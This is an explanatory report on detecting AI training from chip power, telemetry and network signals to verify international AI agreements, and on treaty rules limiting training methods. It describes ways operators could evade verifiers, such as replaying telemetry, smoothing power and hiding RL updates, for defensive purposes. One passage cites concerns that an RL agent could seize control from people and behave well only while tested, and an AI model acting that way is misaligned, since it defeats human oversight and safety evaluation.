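# Inferring How an AI Model Was Trained from Hardware Signals

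## What a chip does during training, and what an outsider can measure

Companies use the same hardware, graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, to train AI models and to run them. A working chip draws current, gives off heat, moves data through its memory and over network cables, and keeps counts of some of its activity. From these signals, an outsider can tell training from ordinary use of a finished model fairly well, at least in the tests published so far. Researchers have hardly tested whether the signals also reveal the kind of training. The objective, meaning the quantity that training raises or lowers, mostly leaves no trace in them.

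The question comes from work on international agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check that others follow rules on large-scale AI. Two of them rely on devices outside the chips: taps on network cables, and sensors for power and similar quantities. In this literature, the operator runs the hardware and the verifier checks what the operator uses it for. The operator declares which workloads (jobs such as training a model or answering users' requests) its chips are running. The verifier has to allow for this declaration being false, and a dishonest operator has every reason to disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Most of the difficulty comes from this disguise, because sorting workloads is much easier when nobody is hiding anything.

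### One step of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token by performing matrix multiplications with each layer of weights in turn. Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times, changing the weights slightly each time.

The cycle starts with the forward pass. The chip runs a batch of examples through all the layers and compares the predictions with the tokens that came next. The loss measures the size of the error. The backward pass then works back through the layers from the loss to compute a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. In a run on many chips, each chip (or group of chips) has usually handled only a share of the batch, so the chips must next send their gradients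 over the network and add them up. Finally, the optimizer update uses the combined gradients to change the weights.

The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy and draw a lot of power, and power falls while the chips exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a resulting cycle of high and low power that repeats about once a second, in step across all the run's chips. The rate of this cycle is the run's iteration cadence. It drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours.

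A chip training alone has no gradients to exchange, but its current still varies within each step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and found that the clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which appears as a short, deep dip in current. Operators can space these dips out for ordinary reasons, such as gradient accumulation, in which a chip runs several small batches forward and backward, sums their gradients, and then updates the weights once.

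### Inference: prefill and decode

Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights. It uses only the forward pass of the training cycle and has two stages that load the chip quite differently. In prefill, the chip can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together, in one burst of dense arithmetic, because they are all available at the start. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For every token, it must fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with a cache of intermediate results for the text so far.

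A busy service handles many users at once, and its software adds and drops requests at every decode step. Decoding has some rhythm, but the changing mix of requests makes it irregular. Prefill bursts occur whenever users happen to send prompts. Kimpson and colleagues base their facility-level detector on the contrast between synchronized training, which has a steady rhythm, and inference, which they model as having none.

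### Counting the operations

Training takes about 6N operations per token, where N is the number of weights. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The usual convention, which *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also follows, counts these as two operations, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass takes twice as many, or 4N, because each layer needs two matrix multiplications, each the same size as the one in the forward pass. One finds the gradients for the layer's own weights, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer.

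The rule leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N should count only those. The chip may also execute more operations than the mathematics requires. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them raises the total to about 8N operations per token. A power meter measures the power used by all executed operations, including the repeated ones.

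A training step for a model with 70 billion weights, on a batch of 4 million tokens, takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million operations, or about 1.7 × 10^18. NVIDIA lists 160 × 10^18 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic for a facility with 40,000 of its current Rubin chips, or 4 × 10^15 per chip. Training runs commonly reach about half of a chip's rated speed, according to Baker and colleagues. At that speed, a thousand of these chips would finish the step in a little under a second, which explains the once-a-second beat. A bigger batch or fewer chips would slow the beat.

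Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat the threefold gap between 2N and 6N as a physical constraint that no operator can escape, because training takes three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens. The ratio holds for equal numbers of tokens, but a meter does not count tokens, so a chip drawing 600 watts could be training on some number of tokens or serving three times as many. Energy is also only a loose guide to the number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues note that the energy of one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where in memory they sit and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls and an outside meter cannot measure. They conclude that power alone puts only a weak limit on how much computing took place. The detectors whose performance has been measured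 therefore rely heavily on how the signal changes over time.

### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

Much of that shape comes from a tug-of-war inside the chip between arithmetic and memory. A chip can do only so many operations a second, and it can move only so many bytes a second between its memory and its arithmetic units. Which limit bites first depends on how many operations the workload performs on each byte it fetches. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* gives the standard formula:

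attainable speed = the smaller of (operations per byte × memory bandwidth) and (peak arithmetic speed)

Work is compute-bound when the chip's arithmetic speed limits it and memory-bound when memory bandwidth does. JAX's *How to Scale Your Model* warns that when moving weights is the bottleneck, a chip can easily run at a tenth of its rated speed.

Jon Peddie Research's *rubin makes inference a rack probem* gives Rubin's peak memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second. Dividing 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second by 22 × 10^12 bytes a second puts the crossover at about 180 operations per byte. A workload that does fewer operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle.

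Decode for a single user falls far below the crossover. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and contributes two operations to each token, so the chip does one operation per byte. With the 70-billion-weight model, fetching 140 gigabytes of weights takes 6.4 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.035 milliseconds. Serving many users together raises the number of operations per byte because one fetch of the weights serves all of them, but reaching the crossover would take about 180 simultaneous requests even if reading the cached text took no time. Prefill on a prompt of a thousand tokens does about a thousand operations per byte, which is well above the crossover, so it is compute-bound. The forward and backward passes of training are also compute-bound, because each fetched weight typically serves thousands of tokens.

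The optimizer update, at the other extreme, does less than one operation per byte moved. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so the chip reads four numbers per weight and writes three back, for perhaps a dozen operations in all. This low ratio explains the dip in current that Gargiulo and Kulp saw. Over a few milliseconds, an observer could mistake prefill for a training forward pass, because the two are nearly the same activity. To tell them apart, the observer has to see what follows, which is a backward pass and an update in training and a stretch of decode in inference.

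### The kinds of training

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the biggest runs use thousands of chips for months.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Each training step has the same phases as before, but the run is normally much shorter.

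LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. The optimizer update changes only a small fraction of the weights, so it produces a shorter signal in the chip's electrical current. LoRA mixed with inference was the hardest disguise to detect in both Gargiulo and Kulp's tests and Rahman and Tajdari's.

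In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, called rollouts, and a program, another model or a person scores them. Training then changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A single RL run therefore contains much ordinary inference alongside its training steps, which makes it hard to classify as either "training" or "inference". Measurements of RL workloads are missing. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 93 training workloads and list no RL among them. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation on language models.

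The training objective is even harder to infer. If an operator replaces the examples in a fine-tuning run with others of the same length, or flips the sign of a reward, the chip carries out the same multiplications in the same order on different numbers. Those numbers do affect how much energy each operation uses, so the change may leave some trace.

### Where an outsider can measure

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), judged that classifying a chip's work from measures such as power would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code. The studies that tested detectors came two years later and took measurements at different distances from the chip.

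The measurements closest to the computation come from the chip itself. NVIDIA's management library reports telemetry such as power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and how busy the processor is. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second, which does not measurably slow the workload; the chip refreshes them some tens of times a second. The weakness is that software on the operator's machine collects the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even high-end chips such as the H100 have no sealed log that would reveal the tampering. An operator could also record the readings from an hour of genuine inference and replay them while training.

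How much this matters depends on who is monitoring whom. A cloud company monitoring a customer controls the host, so the customer can disguise the work but cannot alter the readings. A government monitoring a data centre's owner lacks that control, so the owner could alter the readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari assume three protections that do not yet exist as a deployed system: a tamper-resistant path for reading the counters, a cryptographic signature on the data as it leaves the chip, and a secure start-up process that stops the operator from replacing the monitoring software with a version that flags less.

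Detailed profilers take readings from the same chip for each kernel, or small program that the chip launches, so they have no fixed sampling rate. The H100's hardware counters can track operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A direct count of operations would resolve much of the uncertainty that power readings leave. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and the operator can reach them through the firmware, so they are no harder to falsify than the simple ones. Reading them can also slow the work greatly. Rahman and Tajdari report an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent for NVIDIA's kernel profiler, at which an hour's work would take at least 13 hours.

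Monfared and colleagues try a method that doesn't rely on the counters. The verifier sends the chip timed puzzles, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. This can indicate that a chip is occupied, but it gives little indication of what the chip is doing.

A current probe takes measurements from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around the supply cable and picks up the magnetic field of the changing current, and sampled it 10 million times a second. Most of the useful signal was below about 20,000 cycles a second, and their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran a similar probe at about 200,000 samples a second for 23 hours. A Rogowski coil responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure the absolute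 power level.

The verifier owns the probe, and its readings don't pass through the operator's software. An operator who cannot physically reach the probe cannot forge its output and can only change the readings by changing the chip's workload, which usually slows the work. But the verifier needs physical access to fit a probe to each chip and protect it from tampering, possibly with a permanent presence on site. Covering a whole industry could take millions of probes. Using fewer sensors, such as one per rack, would cost less but provide less information.

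Network taps capture what the chips send one another, and in principle this traffic distinguishes training from inference well. The gradients of the 70-billion-weight model amount to 140 gigabytes at every training step, while a generated token takes a few bytes. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to restrict training, by putting chips in groups of perhaps 128 whose outside connections can carry inference tokens but not training gradients.

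A tap can in principle log every byte that passes, but there is too much data to store it all. Baker and colleagues put the links between individual chips at terabytes a second and those between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second. At those rates, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so a verifier would have to keep random samples or process the data as it arrives. The chip-level links are also proprietary and tightly integrated into the hardware, so the practical place for a tap is between servers, although a tap there misses whatever happens inside each server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all of a cluster's traffic from outside the chips, using taps that both sides would vet. The operator could not easily alter what a tap records, but it could encrypt the traffic or route data around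 the tap, and the agreement would have to address both.

The building's electricity meter is the measurement point farthest from the chips and the simplest to install. Utilities already meter the supply to data centres, but a bill is too coarse for this purpose. Kimpson and colleagues find that the meter must sample at least twice a second and average over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second nearly erases a once-a-second beat. In their scheme, the verifier installs the meter and the operator controls everything behind it. The operator cannot forge the reading but could weaken the beat by putting batteries or power-smoothing equipment between the chips and the meter. A large enough store of energy would flatten it completely. Their evidence comes from simulations, and nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real multi-chip facility.

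### Reading a detector's error rates

All the detectors work in much the same way. They cut the signal into short windows, often 5 to 30 seconds long, and score each window by how much it resembles training (or, in Kimpson's case, how little it resembles the declared work). They then flag the windows that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of training windows flagged, and the false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of permitted windows flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company that does not want to bother its customers.

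Papers often report accuracy first. Accuracy is the share of all windows that the detector labels correctly, and it depends on what the test set contains. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, about 62 percent of the runs are training, so a detector that labeled every run as training would be right on about 62 percent of them.

A small false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's detector flagged about 3 percent of non-training windows. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at that rate a chip that did no training would trigger almost 90 flags a day. If 10 chips in a thousand were secretly used for training, a detector that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the rest would flag about 40 chips, three-quarters of which were not used for training. For this reason, Kimpson raises an alarm only when three of five successive windows cross the threshold,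 and reports alarms per hour of monitoring as well as errors per window.

The false-alarm rate also holds only for the permitted work that the researchers recorded. It could be very different at a data centre that runs RL, or one that runs a permitted job missing from the test set.

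## Which rules would need to know how a model was trained

States could enforce many proposed rules on AI without knowing how developers train their models. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets developers deploy powerful models widely only after an evaluation has found the risks to international security manageable. To check compliance, a verifier would need the evaluation and a way to tell which models are deployed, but would not need to know whether the developer had used reinforcement learning.

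Other rules depend on the training itself, and some require the verifier to find out much more than others. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists some claims that states might want to check: that certain chips do only inference, that the model running on them has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo, which builds verification tools, wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one.

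### Five questions for a verifier

Rules on training require answers to one or more of these questions, which run roughly from the easiest to the hardest to answer from outside the chip:

1. Is this AI work? The same chips can also run weather simulations or render films.
2. Is it training or inference?
3. How much computation does the training use? The verifier needs a total for the whole run, across all its chips and from start to finish.
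4. Which kind of training is it? It could be pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
5. What is the objective, and so what is the model learning to do?

Checking a rule that chips stay switched off would require none of these answers. The order is also only approximate. A verifier who knows how many chips an operator has can calculate, without any sensor, the most computation the operator could have done in a month, though the true figure may be far lower. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is fairly optimistic about the earlier questions. It lists the amount of computing and its division between training and inference among the things states can verify now or in the near future. It also lists the provenance of training data, which is evidence about method but can't be determined with a power meter.

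### A halt to training

Of the rules that still let data centres operate, a ban on all training is the least demanding to verify. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until 2040. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes that under this plan states would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later. In the first phase, operators could run approved models but not train any. The verifier would have to distinguish training from inference and check which model was running.

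This rule has a practical advantage for the verifier, who needs to know only what permitted work looks like. Kimpson built a detector that way, from recordings of idle chips and inference. The verifier could also make training impractical, which would reduce the need to recognize it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a newly trained version of a model is erased before anyone can finish copying it to the servers that would run it. The post's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work around such measures, unless AI is rapidly speeding up the research.

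Reinforcement learning makes the ban harder to apply because generating rollouts counts as inference. An operator could generate them on monitored chips, declare the work as serving users, and send the results to hidden chips that update the weights. The monitored chips would be doing inference, as declared, but the operator would still be training a model. An inference-only scheme therefore has to cover undeclared chips and where the outputs go. Lui's definition of such a scheme includes measures against undeclared computation.

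Lui warns against devoting all or most of the technical and political effort to inference-only verification, though she does not think it is useless. She describes an alternative, training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a limit on the number of operations. She considers it arguably harder to build, but it would let some training continue. If states developed tools only for verifying inference, a complete ban would be the only rule on training they could check. A government that wanted to keep training medical models, for example, would then have little reason to sign an agreement.

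### A limit on the size of training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that allows some training. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop progress toward superintelligence. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, which is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site inspectors representing the United States and China. Smaller runs need no approval. The upper limit is slightly below the scale of leading models in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations.

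To apply these limits, the verifier has to recognize training and add up its operations. It does not need to identify the training method, because the draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, such as pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

A separate, lower limit does depend on the kind of training, because the draft bans post-training above 10^23 operations. Post-training here means any training after a model's pretraining, as well as all training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of them will have public weights, so states cannot stop people from using them but could still prevent large modifications.

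Under these two limits, a run of 5 × 10^23 operations is legal with approval if it pretrains a new model, but illegal if it continues training an existing one. The two runs could use the same chips for the same number of weeks on the same text, and differ only in the weights the operator loaded at the start. The verifier would therefore have to establish where those weights came from.

The post-training limit is also easier to break undetected. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips, running at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed, they would reach 10^23 in 73 days.

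Operators of larger clusters would have to accept continuous on-site verification. The article on chip use lists human inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms built into the chips, operator declarations, and re-runs of declared work. The treaty's technical body could also limit the bandwidth between chips, to separate inference from training, and restrict the chips' numerical precision, to separate AI from other work. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

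Two further provisions directly concern training methods and objectives. Runs above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on an approved list, a term broad enough to include optimizers, data curation and RL algorithms. The technical body may also grant exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and an excepted run may go above 10^24. To enforce such an exception, a verifier would need to know that a very large run was teaching a model to drive and not to write software. To check compliance with these provisions, Scher and colleagues would have the developer submit all the training code and data before the run, and human inspectors would check the code against the list. Sensors could at most help confirm that the run matched the code they had read.

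### A limit on research computing

A treaty that restricts only large training runs leaves developers free to look for better methods in small experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a software overhang, in which improvements pile up unused and progress could jump as soon as someone approves a large run. In the meantime, others could steal the improvements. He favours a cap on the computing used for AI research and development, and gives 10 percent as an example.

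In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how companies could account for such a cap. Each company would log all its workloads, sort them into capabilities work and other work, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, the policy cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing and raises customer service to 51 percent. The policy permits customer service, misuse monitoring and safety research, but not capabilities work above the agreed share.

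The distinction between capabilities work and permitted research doesn't match the distinction between training and inference. Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work anything that helps to make models more capable, even if it also helps safety. This includes training better models, testing new algorithms, generating or filtering data, and running a company's own AI assistants on such projects. Even serving customers counts in part if the company later trains on the conversations. However, a company could train a small model to catch misuse and count that as permitted research. An instrument that separated training from inference perfectly would therefore misclassify much of this work.

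To enforce the cap, an auditor needs to know what each job is for, and the same job can serve either purpose. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to give. They would rely on logs that record who started a job, which code and data it used, and whether its output feeds into training. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent under significant adversarial pressure. Hardware signals would be more useful for detecting computing that never appears in the logs. Lifland treats detecting it as a separate task for the auditor from checking that the visible computing follows the claimed allocation.

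### When a modified model gets a new provider

European law already has a compute test for fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was made. Many companies modify models that others have released, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) set an indicative test for when such a company becomes a provider itself, which is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, it uses a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 for one in the Act's "systemic risk" class.

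This test determines who carries the duties, and work on either side of the line is legal. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count in the same way. A verifier would have to measure the modification, identify the model it started from, and know how much computation a different company had used to train that model, perhaps years earlier. Sensors at the modifier's data centre could not provide that last figure.

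The European test and the draft treaty can classify the same run very differently. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. A company that fine-tuned it with 5 × 10^23 operations would be well under the European threshold of 1.3 × 10^24 and would take on no duties as a provider. Under the treaty, the same run would be five times the limit.

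### A ban on one kind of agent

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, proposed the rule that depends most on how a model was trained. It would bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", systems designed to choose the plan that best serves a given goal over a long period. Its main concern is agents trained by reinforcement learning. A capable enough agent could secure its reward by taking control away from people, and it might recognize a safety test and behave well until the test was over. Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing cannot show such an agent to be safe, so developers should not build one, and governments should tightly control the resources needed to do so.

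The permitted work includes models trained to imitate text, and weaker or more short-sighted agents. To enforce the ban, a verifier would first have to recognize reinforcement learning, and then find out how far ahead the training rewards the agent for planning. In the standard mathematics of RL, the agent learns to maximize a discounted sum of rewards:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its value. At γ = 0.999, it counts for about 95 percent. A developer can therefore turn a short-sighted objective into a far-sighted one by changing this one number, and for rollouts of the same length the chips carry out the same operations. The agent's capability would need a separate measure,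 and the obvious candidate is again the amount of computation used to train it.

### Whether rules should restrict method at all

One argument for rules on training method is that a cap on compute alone is crude, because it treats very different training runs alike. A developer could use 10^23 operations to pretrain a modest language model, or to turn a much larger model into an agent that can work unsupervised for days through reinforcement learning. Most people worried about AI would be far more concerned about the second run. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training is done.

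Reinforcement learning also makes it unclear what a cap should count. Suppose a developer generates ten tokens of rollouts for every one it trains on, and discards the rest. If a model with N weights takes 2N operations per generated token and 6N per training token, then each token trained on requires 20N operations for generation and 6N for training. The total is 26N if generation counts as part of the run and 6N if it doesn't. The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in the total, while the draft treaty's definition does not mention generation separately. The ambiguity matters more as developers change how they use their computing. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a shift from pretraining toward inference, and argues that its effect on governance depends on whether the extra inference serves outside users or is part of a more complex training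 programme within the lab.

Finer rules can also be more permissive. A state that can check only whether chips are training has to choose between banning useful work and allowing dangerous work. Scher and colleagues write that, in monitoring generally, finer-grained control allows more use of AI chips for safe applications, with fewer inspections. Some safeguards are themselves rules about method. Lifland mentions a requirement not to use "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Current models mostly reason in written text.

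The main argument against banning a named training method is that methods change faster than treaties, and a ban encourages developers to find a substitute. A substitute for reinforcement learning (RL) can be easy to find. A developer can have a model attempt many problems, keep the successful attempts and fine-tune the model on them. The first stage looks like inference and the second like supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, both of which would be permitted, and the stages can take place weeks apart in different buildings. The two methods also overlap mathematically. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the simplest RL update on fresh rollouts points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the successful ones. A treaty that banned RL but allowed fine-tuning would therefore have to specify how to classify this kind of training.

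Numerical limits also leave less room for disputes over wording. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Rules on method are also more intrusive, because inspectors have to read code and data that companies and governments guard closely. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* nevertheless proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading labs, with read-only access to code, work logs and computing records. States willing to accept such inspections could enforce detailed rules on method and would depend much less on hardware signals.

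Compute caps go out of date too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a run at the 10^24-operation limit would match a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations at the start. Single inventions can speed this up. For example, the same research attributes a 7.2-fold reduction in computation to the transformer, the design behind current language models. For this reason the draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods. But states can update an outdated cap by agreeing on one new number, whereas with an outdated definition of a training method they have to agree on whether it covers a technique nobody had thought of when they signed.

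The treaty's list of approved techniques is meant to avoid that argument. Any technique not on the list is forbidden above 10^22 operations, so developers gain nothing by inventing one that the drafters didn't name. The rule also bans harmless improvements until the technical body approves them, and either the United States or China could veto the approval.

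## What pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each demand of the hardware

Hardware signals can help enforce a rule about training method only if the methods load the hardware differently. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) do, but less than their names suggest, because all three use the same training step. They differ in how much the chips hold in memory, what the chips send one another, how long the run lasts and, in RL, what happens between updates. The traces are clearest when the operator has nothing to hide, so it makes sense to work out that case first.

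Olmo 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, is a good worked example because the Allen Institute for AI has published unusually detailed records for it. The institute trained it on NVIDIA H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes a second between its memory and its arithmetic units and perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second.

### Memory

A model with 32 billion weights occupies 64 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 can just hold a copy for inference. Training with the Adam optimizer and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers takes 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and four for each of Adam's two running averages. The total is 512 gigabytes, which would fill more than six H100s before the forward pass had stored any intermediate results.

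This eightfold difference is hard to see in a chip's memory counter. Inference software usually reserves most of the spare memory for the cache of text in progress, so the chip can appear nearly full in either case. The difference is more useful for estimating the minimum number of chips a job needs. One or two H100s can serve the model, but they cannot fully train it unless the operator keeps most of the training state in the host computer's memory, which slows the work.

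### Pretraining

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family, gives a pretraining speed of 1,960 tokens a second per chip for the 32-billion-parameter model, or about 41 percent of the chip's rated speed. At that speed, 1,024 H100s would take two seconds to complete a training step on a batch of 4 million tokens, which requires 7.7 × 10^17 operations. Arithmetic speed would be the bottleneck for nearly all of that time.

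The network carries the gradients, which take up 64 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. If each server of eight chips holds one copy of the model, 128 servers have to combine their gradients at every step. In the standard ring arrangement, each server passes pieces of the sum to its neighbour. It sends about 127 gigabytes per step, almost twice the size of the gradients, and receives the same amount. Across the cluster, the servers send about 16 terabytes every two seconds. Many operators save memory by splitting the weights across servers. The servers then also have to send one another weights during the forward and backward passes, which raises the traffic by about half.

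The splitting also affects how long the optimizer update lasts. The update reads and writes about 28 bytes per weight. It takes about 33 milliseconds when eight chips share it, which is long enough for a fairly slow sensor to detect, but only about a quarter of a millisecond when all 1,024 chips do, and then only something like a current probe could detect the dip. In large runs, the pauses for communication may be easier to detect than the update.

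Even during those pauses, power may drop only slightly. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the power of each chip in the Olmo 3 runs at sub-second intervals. During pretraining the H100s averaged 620 to 649 watts, against a rated maximum of 700, which they attribute to good overlap between computation and communication. An operator who tunes a run well therefore weakens the rhythm unintentionally, because the chips spend little time waiting.

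The other mark of pretraining is its length. The final run for the 32-billion-weight model took 1.05 million chip-hours, which would be about six weeks on 1,024 chips. At 4 million tokens a step, its 6 trillion tokens would need 1.5 million nearly identical steps. The chips would also periodically write a checkpoint to storage so the run could resume after a failure. The precise weights and Adam's averages in each checkpoint would alone take up 384 gigabytes.

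### Fine-tuning

Full supervised fine-tuning has the same phases as pretraining, in the same order, with the same 512 gigabytes of training state and 64 gigabytes of gradients. It usually runs on fewer chips with smaller batches. At the Olmo speed, 64 chips process a batch of half a million tokens in four seconds, so fine-tuning has the same kind of cycle as pretraining. Examples of uneven length can make the cycle less regular, unless the developer packs them into blocks of equal size.

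Power doesn't separate pretraining from supervised fine-tuning either. Morrison and colleagues give 560 to 660 watts per chip for supervised fine-tuning, a range that contains the whole pretraining range. They measured only 272 to 361 watts for direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But a reading of 350 watts could also come from training a model to predict the next token. The stage that taught the smaller, 7-billion-weight Olmo model to handle long texts trained it this way and averaged about 348 watts, calculated from the stage's energy and chip-hours.

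Run length separates pretraining from fine-tuning better. One of the two fine-tuning runs that taught the 32-billion-weight model to reason step by step took 9,015 chip-hours, less than a hundredth of the pretraining figure. But developers now add shorter stages after the main pretraining run, and these fall in the same range as fine-tuning. Olmo's long-text stage took 23,497 chip-hours, and each of two stages on specially chosen data took about 14,500. A verifier who saw a run of 15,000 chip-hours could rule out the pretraining of a model this large from scratch, but could not tell whether the run was fine-tuning or one of these later stages.

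The amount of data read from storage at the start of a run may also help distinguish fine-tuning from pretraining. A fine-tuning run normally begins by loading 64 gigabytes of finished weights. A pretraining run begins with random weights or, if it is resuming after a failure, loads a checkpoint that includes Adam's averages and is several times larger than the finished weights.

LoRA changes the load on the hardware much more, because the original weights stay fixed. Suppose LoRA adds 160 million weights, equal to half a percent of the model. They need 2.6 gigabytes of training state, which brings the total to about 67 gigabytes, so the job could fit on one H100 if the examples are short. The gradients shrink from 64 gigabytes to about a third of a gigabyte, and the update takes just over a millisecond on a single chip.

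LoRA also needs fewer operations. The backward pass skips the 2N operations per token normally used to compute gradients for the fixed weights, so the total is about 4N instead of 6N. LoRA therefore needs only about twice as many operations per token as inference, rather than the threefold gap that Rahman and Tajdari regard as inescapable. This may partly explain why LoRA was so hard to detect when mixed with inference.

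### Measured power during fine-tuning

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) published power recordings of a fine-tuning job in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Meta's Llama-2 70B language model on a collection of government reports. They ran the job on 2, 4, 8 or 16 servers with four H100s each and recorded the power draw of every processor and graphics chip ten times a second.

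Power rose for about the first three minutes of each run, while the software loaded the model and divided it among the chips. It then swung rapidly, with gaps of low activity in between. Vercellino and colleagues attribute the swings to the training step, in which the chips alternate between computing, communicating and fetching data from the host computer. The job also paused every 48 steps to evaluate the model.

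The standard deviation of the swings rose in proportion to the number of servers, which implies that the servers fluctuated together. Going from 2 servers to 16 should then multiply the standard deviation by eight. If the servers had fluctuated independently, many of the swings would have cancelled out, and the standard deviation would have risen only about 2.8 times. Fluctuating together could make training easier to detect from outside the building, although the start-up period and the evaluations also contribute to the variation.

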